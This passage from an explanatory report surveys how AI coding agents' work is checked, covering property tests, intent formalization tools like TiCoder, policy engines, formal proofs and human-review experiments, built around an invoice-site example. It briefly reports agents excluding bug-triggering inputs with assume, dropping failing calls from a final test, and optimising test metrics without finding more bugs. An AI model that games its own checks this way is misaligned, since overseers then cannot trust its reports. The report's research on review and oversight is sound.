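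Neither large study of agents tested rules like the invoice rule. None of the ten programs in the study by Naziri and colleagues is a web application whose customers own records. Jing and colleagues left out bugs that a test can't reach without files or network connections, and they give bugs that depend on a database's state as a common example of what doesn't fit their benchmark. Their success rates may not carry over to the invoice site, where a test has to create accounts, log in and store records before it can check anything.

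### Where the method fails

Agents can propose a property that nobody intended. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, the agent tested the seemingly safe rule that a date library's Easter function always returns a Sunday. For one calendar, the function sometimes returned another day, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ. In another case, the agent assumed that a class called LookupDict would behave like a Python dictionary, because of its name and because it was built on one. A maintainer had already told someone else that the class was not meant to. Maaz and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the agent can't tell a deliberate departure from expected behavior from a bug.

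Properties are often wrong even when people write them. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were divided about evenly among the generators, the specification and the program. A failing test is therefore a reason to check the rule as well as the code. They considered errors in the specification worth finding because each one revealed a misunderstanding of what the program does.

Some rules are hard to test because the program doesn't show the behaviour they concern. Cronie's manual specifies which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but the program's output doesn't show how it read a given line. An agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, then adding the line in question and checking whether the program reported an error for exceeding the limit. Few rules can be tested this way. If the invoice site emails a PDF to the wrong customer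 overnight, its reply to every request may still look normal, so the test needs access to the outgoing mail.

A generator can also leave out the inputs that would fail. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards inputs a test isn't meant to cover. Jing and colleagues studied samples of missed bugs and found that in 31% of cases the agent had used `assume` to exclude the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range of values didn't include them. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which an agent reported a failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but the agent's final test no longer generated the calls that failed. They recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude.

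In the invoice test, the line `assume(caller == owner)` would discard every draw in which the caller isn't the owner. The test would still include two accounts and make 100 successful draws, but it could never find the flaw. Numerical targets for generators don't solve this. Keles reports that agents can optimise the metric without making the tests better at finding bugs. A reviewer should therefore read the generator and the `assume` lines as carefully as the assertion.

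More draws also don't help if the property itself is wrong. As with ordinary tests, an agent that misread the owner's instruction may repeat its mistake in the property. Here it would write the shared-office version of the last line, and the handler would pass on every draw. If a programmer later adds the ownership check that the owner wanted, the test fails, so the repair looks like a bug.

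## Getting the intention from the person who holds it

An agent that misreads the owner's instruction can write code, tests and properties that agree with one another but are all wrong, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention it should match exists only in the user's head.

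Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean translating a user's informal intent into specifications a computer can check. The user has limited time and may not read code, so the practical problem is learning as much as possible from a few questions they can answer.

### Testing a specification before any code exists

Lahiri judges a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects all incorrect behaviour. (Barr and colleagues use the two words the other way round for oracles.) Measuring both requires only some inputs with their correct outputs. A sound specification accepts every pair. To measure completeness, a tool alters the outputs and calculates the share of the altered outputs that the specification rejects.

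*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) applied this to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification. One task was to find the elements common to two lists. GPT-4's specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. The researchers who built the dataset had labelled this specification "strong".

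For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. The specification accepts this answer and rejects [6], because 6 is in only one of the lists. But it also accepts [4], [5] and even an empty list, because none of these contains a wrong element. Its completeness score was 0.6. To fix the specification, we can require that an element is in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists.

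An authorization rule can have the same gap. If the specification requires only that every invoice on a customer's page belongs to that customer, a blank page satisfies it. The two-account test avoids this because it requires what is accepted to exactly match what is permitted.

Lahiri's tool scored 64 specifications, using three tests for each and up to five altered outputs per test. Its scores mostly agreed with the human labels, but it found at least three specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. It also rejected some specifications because the tests were wrong. In one case, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The tool uses tests to represent what the user wants, and they can represent it incorrectly.

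The choice of altered outputs matters too. Lahiri's tool made random changes, such as dropping an element from a list. A random change to a list of invoices would rarely add one that belongs to a colleague, so a specification could score well without settling whether colleagues share invoices.

Passing a verifier is a much weaker sign of a specification's quality than scores for how many correct runs the specification accepts and how many wrong outputs it rejects. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) had language models and two older tools, including Daikon, write specifications for Java methods, and examined the 14,936 that a verifier accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the method's result. Only 35.6% accepted most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more of the tasks when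 they received such scores as feedback.

In this study, the researchers replaced the names of classes and methods with neutral ones, which made the task harder for the models by removing a useful clue to their purpose. The correct runs also came from each method's reference code, so a high score means that a specification describes the code well. Such a specification matches what the owner wants only if the code is right.

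### Asking about a case where the programs differ

A test can also serve as a question to the user. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that works in four steps:

1. The user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Each test consists of an input and a proposed output.
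2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and selects the test that divides the programs most evenly.
3. It shows this test to the user, who answers that the output is right, that it is wrong, or that the function isn't meant to handle this input.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then selects another test.

After a few rounds, the user receives a ranked list of the remaining programs, along with the approved tests, which can stay in the project.

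In one example, the user wants a function that recognises two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Some candidate programs also accept three runs, so TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user answers no, and TiCoder discards those candidates. The user doesn't need to read any of the programs or to have thought of this case beforehand.

TiCoder ranks a test by counting the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With eight candidates, an even split scores 4/4 = 1 and a split of seven to one scores 1/7. Suppose exactly one candidate is right and all are equally likely. The even split leaves four candidates whatever the user answers, and three such questions always find the right program. The uneven split leaves seven candidates with probability 7/8 and one with probability 1/8, an average of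 6.25. If every question separates just one candidate from the rest, finding the right program takes 4.4 questions on average and can take seven.

This ranking doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do. If seven versions of the invoice handler check ownership and one doesn't, the question that would expose the leak scores only 1/7, while a question about the date format could score 1 and come first.

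TiCoder's questions also can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the candidates share. If all eight let any logged-in user download any invoice, a test of that behaviour splits them eight to zero and scores 0. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) provides some evidence that agents do fill gaps in the same way. In the study, agents wrote the same code change three times from one specification. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of failed attempts averaged 0.86 and pairs of successful ones 0.89. Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that vague specifications lead separate agents to the same wrong solution.

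### What the study of 15 people measured

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 people on three short Python tasks. For each one, they had to pick the correct program from a list of suggestions or say that none was correct. Everyone did one task with only a list of five programs, one after judging whether two proposed tests were right, and one after supplying the outputs for two tests themselves.

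Participants were correct 40% of the time with the plain list and 84% after judging tests. When they supplied the outputs, they were correct 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the plain list. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder, and neither version made the tasks take longer. Lahiri's 2026 article describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but the original paper lists six people from industry and nine from academia.

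One task suggests why judging an output was easier than supplying it. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. When a user supplies or accepts a wrong output like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

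The researchers gave participants the task descriptions, so the study measured how well people match code to an intention somebody else had written down. They also chose tests that each ruled out one or two of the five programs. An owner's questions about a new application would not be guaranteed to rule out any programs.

A larger experiment used the reference solution, rather than a person, to answer the questions. On one benchmark, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct on 67% of tasks with no questions, 82% after one right-or-wrong question, and 84% after five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. The tasks were also short functions, and a whole application probably leaves far more questions open.

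### Intentions written in prose

An answer given only in chat won't help the next agent that changes the code. In spec-driven development, people write a specification first, and the agent generates code to match it. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, describes four phases: specify, plan, implement and validate. Some teams use the specification only to start the work, some keep it up to date alongside the code, and some edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

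This takes a lot of work from the owner, who has to anticipate the important cases and keep the text current. Alenezi accepts that the effort isn't worthwhile for simpler projects. The article gathers published results and adds no new experiments. One result it cites is a 73% reduction in security defects when specifications included a fixed set of security rules. Those rules came from regulations and a public catalogue of weaknesses, so the figure is weak evidence about rules that only the owner could supply.

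A written specification can also fail to constrain the agent. Lahiri notes that tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit produce informal text that no program can check against the code. A longer prompt isn't always safer. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a detailed technical prompt brought flaws back more often than a short one.

Paltenghi and Chandra's system, AfterVibe, requires less of the owner because it writes the specification after the code is changed. A model reads the conversation between developer and agent and the resulting code change, then writes down the purpose, the essential design decisions, the facts that a newcomer couldn't find in the project, and a list of required behaviours. To test this text, a second agent that has seen neither the conversation nor the new code tries to reproduce the change from it. The result gets up to three points for passing tests from the original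 session, up to two for meeting separately extracted conditions, and up to one for a model's overall judgement.

On 72 real changes from one company, the recovered specifications averaged 5.06 out of 6, while the summaries that developers had written for code review averaged 4.23. In one case, a cleanup tool was supposed to skip a customer only if two lists were both empty. The developer's summary left this out, and the agent working from it wrote code that stopped if either list was empty. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, who write summaries for reviewers with access to the code. Up to three rounds of revision raised AfterVibe's average to 5.74, but the average could not fall because the researchers kept the best version for each change.

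The recovered text averaged about 7,000 characters, compared with 42,000 for the code change, so an owner could plausibly read it. But a high score doesn't mean the owner would agree with the text. AfterVibe treats whatever the developer accepted during the session as what the developer wanted. If the agent let every user download every invoice and nobody noticed, a faithful specification would include that behaviour, and the second agent would reproduce it and score well. To catch the mistake, an owner would have to read "any logged-in user can download any invoice" and object. Paltenghi and Chandra haven't yet tested whether people reviewing these specifications notice such mistakes.

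### Rules that a machine enforces

A developer can also attach the owner's rules to the code. *Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) lets developers add annotations to a Python program, for example that a block of code must never run unless the user is an administrator. A monitor checks these rules while the program runs and turns any violation into a crash. A fuzzer sends the program large numbers of unusual inputs to trigger violations.

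On a set of 35 flaws in deliberately insecure applications, the fuzzer detected all 35 with annotations and none without them, even when the researchers gave it the exact inputs that trigger the flaws. Without annotations, the fuzzer could reach the flaws but had no rule for recognising them.

One of the researchers then annotated 47 applications with known flaws, using the documentation and knowing only the general type of flaw in each. The fuzzer found 43 of the flaws. One of the four it missed was in Apache Superset, a data-analysis program whose detailed permission system the researchers didn't understand well enough to write a useful rule. The project's own developers would probably have written a better one.

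Annotating a popular project took about an hour on average, and this work led to the discovery of 22 previously unknown flaws. Only one came from a rule about who may access an object. Most of the others involved sensitive data in log files, unsafe file handling or running untrusted code. In one false alarm, a program wrote an access token to a temporary file, and the researchers had to ask the developer to learn that this was intended.

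Access control was also the hardest part for newcomers. Eleven people who had never used Anota annotated six unfamiliar applications, and their annotations caught the flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Seven of the eleven failed attempts involved the same access-control flaw. Wang and colleagues say Anota isn't ideal for such cases, because a developer who knows that an address needs protection can just protect it. An annotation may still help if the developer's check is wrong or another path leads to the same data.

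Annotations sit beside particular pieces of code, so an agent that adds a handler next month may leave them out. A central policy puts the rule in one place. In Cedar, the policy language and engine in which Keles's library found two bugs, the rule for private invoices could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.account == principal.account };
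```

The principal is the user making the request, and the resource is the invoice. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. In the office with shared invoices, the policy would omit the condition in the second line. An owner could confirm either version after hearing it in plain English, and would also have to name the exceptions, such as support staff.

Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can enforce a similar rule on the rows of a table. The database then adds the ownership condition to every query on the invoices table. If customer 7 requests customer 9's invoice, even the original handler, which selects an invoice by its number alone, finds nothing to send.

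The case for central policies seems to rest more on this design than on measurements of how many flaws they prevent. Wang and colleagues built Anota on the same principle of separating the policy from its enforcement, but their results don't measure the benefit of keeping the policy in one place. Central policies also leave gaps. Cedar protects a handler only if the application calls Cedar before each action. Database rules need the identity of the customer making the request, and privileged database accounts can bypass them. If the job that emails invoices overnight uses such an account, it can still send a PDF to the wrong customer. A mistake in the policy affects every handler, although the owner has only one place to look for it.

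### What a formal proof adds

Tests and run-time checks cover only the cases that occur. A formal proof can show that code obeys a rule for every input in a stated range, including rare ones such as an invoice that moved between merged accounts. Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a separate program, the proof checker, can reject any invalid one. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the model makes things up along the way. The checker is small and itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

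These proofs used to require years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where test programs pass data to the libraries. They show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB and on a model of one type of processor running Linux.

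Almost no owner wants a library to crash or corrupt memory, so Claude could prove most of what it did without knowing what a particular owner wanted. Assertions are a partial exception, because a developer may have used one to state a rule specific to the library. The proofs don't show that a library's output is what its users want, unless an assertion requires it.

For the invoice site, the statement to prove would be

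for all users u and invoices r: accepted(u, r) = permitted(u, r)

Somebody still has to define "permitted". If an agent defines it as true for every logged-in user, the handler without an ownership check has a valid proof. With the right definition, the proof would rule out every unauthorized request to that handler, which no number of random tests could do. It still wouldn't apply to the search page that reveals how many invoices other customers have, because the statement being proved doesn't cover search results. As proofs become easier to produce, checking the statement is likely to take a larger share of human effort.

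### Intentions the owner has not formed yet

Sometimes the owner has never considered the case an agent asks about. When two customers merge, the owner may not form a view on whether the old account should keep access to its invoices until somebody complains or a test shows the result. Concrete examples seem to help people at this stage. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, participants without TiCoder's tests struggled even to put their questions about a task into words until they made up an example.

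*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system with writing a contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

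Contracts have such gaps because people can't imagine every situation, some situations aren't worth the effort of writing down, and others are hard to describe or verify. The parties may also leave terms open on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in specifying an AI system's rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Their argument concerns reward functions, but the same reasons apply to the instructions and specifications that owners give to coding agents.

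Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in human contracts with implied terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could draw on the same sources. Custom would help an agent guess that two unrelated companies shouldn't see each other's invoices, but would help less with merged accounts, where reasonable owners could choose differently.

Measures of soundness and completeness depend on the right outputs already being settled. If the owner sees the finished site and decides that colleagues should share invoices after all, a specification that scored perfectly the day before is now wrong, even though nobody made a mistake in writing it. Showing the owner working examples early makes such changes less work, but each example takes the owner's time, and during a long run the agent must also judge when a question is worth an interruption.

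## What human reviewers catch and miss

After an agent's work passes the automatic checks, a person usually decides whether to accept it. That person may be the owner, a programmer on the owner's team or an outside auditor. Their review protects the owner only if they notice what the checks missed. Several experiments have measured how often reviewers notice.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function for each task, and the participant decided when the function was ready to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, an error that passes every check the reviewer has been given.

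Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the introduction stated that the checks covered only basic functionality. A task brief listed all the requirements, and participants could reopen it at any time. Of the 72 silent-defect tasks, 71 have usable records, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of those (39%).

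### Where the checking stopped

In one task, the function had to add up each member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. For a member with an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50, the code returns 50 instead of 0.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks. The table's last column shows what each stage could look like in the refund task.

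| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 | Example from the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required ones | 65 | Running the supplied example again |
| A check of a risk related to the requirements | 40 | Testing a cancelled charge |
| Evidence that exposes the defect | 35 | Testing a charge of 50 with a refund of 50, and getting 50 |
| Recognising the defect | 30 | Realising that the total should be 0 |
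| Fixing the defect | 26 | Making the code subtract refunds |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never checked anything specific to the task. In six of these, the participant relied on the required checks alone. In most of the others, the participant reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" the code without telling it what to look for. In the remaining 14 failures, the participant did check something specific to the task. Five participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, five produced output that showed the defect but didn't recognise it, and four recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

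So the hardest part for participants was thinking of what might be wrong. Once they had evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 tasks. This suggests that a tool could help by showing reviewers a well-chosen test case, as TiCoder does with its questions. But the people who thought of a revealing test may also have been the best at interpreting one, so others could benefit less.

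The 39% average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, more often than any other. Only 1 of 12 succeeded at the hardest task, merging overlapping class bookings for the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single booking. That output looks reasonable, and a business that wants to know when a room is in continuous use might prefer it, but participants had to notice that this brief asked for something else.

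Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Confidence, effort and time

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect. Their average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded. A reviewer's confidence therefore barely helps in deciding which approvals need a second look.

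After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success rate on silent defects rose from 10 out of 36 to 18 out of 35 in the last three, while their confidence hardly changed. About 91% did some extra checking in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. Seeing the results may have caused the improvement, but practice could also explain it, because the study had no comparison group that continued without feedback. One participant began to suspect traps in the tasks after failing one, which may have made the second round less like ordinary work.

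Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A team could therefore learn something when a reviewer reports being less thorough than usual, but not from comparing two reviewers' ratings.

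Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference is probably time spent repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the defect.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Over the whole session, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the fading effect suggestive. If it is real, reviewers would be least alert with an agent whose work nearly always looks right.

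The laboratory setting may have lowered the success rate, since one participant found the tasks low-stakes and said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. But the functions were short and each reviewer examined only one at a time, whereas an agent's changes to a real application can run to thousands of lines.

### From written requirements to unwritten ones

The participants in this experiment missed intentions that somebody had written down for them. An unwritten rule would make two of the stages harder. Reviewers would have to think of the risk without a list of requirements, and they would have to know what should happen in order to understand the evidence. For instance, a reviewer who manages to open another customer's invoice will recognise a defect only if they know that invoices are private.

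An outside reviewer would therefore probably miss more defects of this kind than the participants did. The site's owner might miss fewer, because the owner already knows the rule, while the participants were new to the business. METR's maintainers, who rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, had this kind of inside knowledge. But an owner can forget to check a rule that seems too obvious to mention, and Dissanayake and colleagues report no result that indicates how often that happens.

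An older experiment comes closer to testing an unwritten rule. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked people to review a code change for managing employees' vacations, without mentioning security. They received 146 valid responses, mostly from software developers. Eighty participants got a version with an SQL injection flaw, and the other 66 got one that let employees buy extra vacation days but didn't check that the number was positive. An employee who entered minus five days would be paid instead of charged.

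In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative number. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers who found the SQL flaw was about three times as high.

Many of those who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice. The negative-number flaw doesn't match a familiar pattern, so a reviewer has to work out what would happen and decide that the company wouldn't want it. Nearly every employer would object to paying staff for a purchase, but one that lets employees sell back unused days might build this feature on purpose. The flaw resembles the negative orders that most of the agents accepted in Tenzai's test. The experiment had only one example of each type, so it can't show how large the gap is for business-logic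 flaws in general, but the direction of the gap fits the idea that reviewers recognise a known bad pattern more easily than they reconstruct a rule.

Few experiments, if any, plant authorization flaws for human reviewers to find. The nearest evidence comes from *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which describes 14 sessions of developers working with AI coding assistants. In one, the assistant wrote code for updating a user's profile. The code took the user's id from the request, which the sender can change, instead of from the login session, so any user could edit anyone's profile. The developer immediately noticed, unprompted, and said that the authorization check was missing.

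Only one other participant caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned, by asking the assistant whether it had further concerns. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. These numbers aren't a detection rate for authorization flaws, because the assistants produced different problems in different sessions, but they suggest that many developers don't look for unstated security requirements unless prompted.

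### Warnings and checklists

After the first review, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of 80 participants, 28 had missed the SQL injection; 13 of them now found it, and 15 still did not. Of 66 participants, 52 had missed the negative number; only 7 of them now found it, and 45 still did not.

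Some of those who missed the negative number said they hadn't paid enough attention or had focused on other aspects of the code. Others mistook an unrelated bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check that participants were taking the review seriously. A warning can therefore make reviewers search harder without preventing them from settling on the wrong problem.

Reviewers can miss flaws even when they are looking only for security problems. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers examined a small web application with seven known flaws. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. The flaws were of three well-known kinds, namely SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script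 in another visitor's browser) and cross-site request forgery (which lets a hostile website send requests in a logged-in user's name). A reviewer can recognise all three kinds without knowing who is allowed to see what in the application.

A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), compared a general instruction to look for security problems with more detailed help. The researchers asked 150 people to review code that registers new users on a website. The code had two flaws. It could write private data, such as the user's email address, to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

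One group received no security instructions. A second was told to look for security problems. A third got the same instruction and a checklist of 22 questions, and a fourth got a checklist of seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found private data in the log | Found the outdated password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 | 7 |
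| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 | 28 |

The plain instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added nothing significant. Braz and colleagues conclude that developers often miss flaws because they aren't thinking about security when they review. Lack of knowledge mattered too, since some reviewers who had been told to look for security problems said they didn't know MD5 was unsafe.

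For the invoice handler, an instruction to look for security problems might prompt a reviewer to ask whether anything stops one customer from opening another's invoice, but the reviewer still wouldn't know whether that access should be blocked. A checklist could supply that information if it included the owner's own rules, such as "customers see only their own account's invoices". The checklists in this experiment contained general security questions, so their failure to help is little evidence against a checklist of the owner's rules. However, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the application's own requirements in front of them and still missed most of the silent defects. A written rule probably helps a reviewer most when it comes with a specific case to try.

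### What human testers find that tools miss

People can also look for flaws by using an application instead of reading its code. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared manual testing with automated tools on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used four methods:

- In exploratory testing, 62 students tried to break into the system without a test plan. Their assignment asked for three hours each.
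- In systematic testing, testers carried out 131 planned tests based on a published security standard.
- Two dynamic tools attacked the running application automatically.
- Two static tools searched the source code for dangerous patterns.

The static tools found the most flaws, 823, but most were minor. Exploratory testing found the most of the more severe flaws, 165, followed by the static tools with 142, systematic testing with 32 and the dynamic tools with 17. The methods found largely different flaws. The static tools found only one of the flaws that the other three methods found.

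The difference was largest for authorization. Exploratory testing found 13 severe flaws that the researchers classed as improper authorization. Systematic testing found one of these 13, and the automated tools found none.

This result is hard to see in the summary figures for the wider category of broken access control. The static tools found 28 severe flaws in that category, against 15 for exploratory testing, but all 28 were of two types with recognisable patterns. Nineteen could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and nine could send visitors to an untrusted website. A company that counted only "access control" findings might conclude that its tools were covering authorization when they had found no flaws like the one in the invoice handler.

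A student who logs in as an ordinary user and reaches an administrator's page can often tell that something is wrong from a general idea of how a medical records system should work. The student is using that general knowledge in place of the owner's policy, and it would help less with rules particular to one hospital. The OpenMRS team also knew things that the researchers didn't. Some error messages revealed details of the source code, which is normally a security concern. The team considered this a low priority because anyone can already read OpenMRS's code, and the researchers downgraded those flaws.

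These counts don't show what share of the authorization flaws people catch, since nobody knows how many OpenMRS has. The students also had an advantage in numbers, and 100 of the 165 severe flaws they found were of a single well-known type, in which the site runs a script that an attacker has typed into a form. But when student teams recorded their time, they found flaws faster by exploratory testing (a median of 2.43 per hour) than with static tools (1.18).

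The tools in this comparison followed fixed rules. Language models have since changed what automation can do. Duarte and colleagues argue from their results that a machine can now do the reading an authorization audit requires, leaving the reviewer to check its claims. The OpenMRS comparison is therefore better evidence of the limits of pattern matching than of what only people can find.

### How developers review agents' code

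Developers may review code differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

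Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line passage. Many also said they had read it more thoroughly. But their eyes jumped about the same distance from one point to the next with and without the label, and those jumps tend to be shorter when people read carefully line by line. The researchers had planted faults to make the review realistic but didn't measure who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped participants find more.

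Twelve of the 32 reviewers applied different standards to labelled code, depending on what they expected an AI to get wrong. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A reviewer in the first group might tidy the names in an agent's invoice handler without checking who can call it.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some used it as background for understanding the code, while others treated it as a requirement and repeatedly compared the code with it. Such comparisons could help with flaws that depend on intent. A reviewer who sees the owner's instruction about PDF downloads beside the code has at least the word "their" as a clue that ownership matters. But comparing code with a prompt can't reveal a rule that the prompt leaves out.

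Developers say they read less carefully in their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them experienced programmers who used agents at least several times a week. They rarely watched an agent work and mostly relied on reviewing the result. Some read every line, especially when other people's systems depended on the code. Many used shortcuts, because agents produce a lot of code and the developers found it harder to understand than their own. If they asked an agent for a correction, they might have to review everything again, because it could have changed other parts of the code.

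One shortcut was to read the agent's plan and assume that the code followed it. This can save effort in checking intent, because an owner can object to a wrong rule before the agent writes the code. It works only if the plan includes the rule and the agent follows it. A plan is unlikely to mention who owns an invoice if the agent never considered the question.

Another shortcut was to accept code because it passed the tests. One developer suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the product's designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. Reviewers would then read the tests instead, which would be shorter and perhaps clearer, but they would still have to notice any missing test.

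Developers also skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though two agents can also agree because they made the same mistake.

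The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed knew that agents miss things people consider obvious. Some mentioned security and performance, which experienced programmers consider without being told. But the developers couldn't always predict how much they needed to spell out for an agent, and several had trouble putting their intentions into words at all. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews identified the shortcuts developers use but didn't measure how many flaws get through as a result.

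## AI reviewers, debate and rewards based on checks

Agents write more code than people can read carefully, so many teams now also have an AI system review it. An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a proposed change, usually with its description and some of the surrounding code, and writes comments on specific lines. Some reviewers are agents that can also open other files or run the program. A typical comment describes a problem and offers replacement code. A programmer, or the agent that wrote the change, then decides whether to use it.

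### From CriticGPT to everyday reviewers

OpenAI built CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training. A model trained on such ratings can learn only what the raters can judge, and code is hard to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained the critic itself with human feedback. On code containing errors that language models had made naturally, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

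A reviewer's catch rate is the share of flawed changes in which it reports the flaw. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct changes in which it reports a flaw. In February 2025, the preview version of GitHub's Copilot code review had a very low catch rate. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, gave it seven collections of programs with hundreds of known flaws, and it wrote fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. It read 1,011 files of WebGoat, a teaching application that OWASP made insecure on purpose, and commented only on one typing error. Reviewers are rarely given a whole application as a single change, but Copilot also missed an SQL injection in a nine-file test case.

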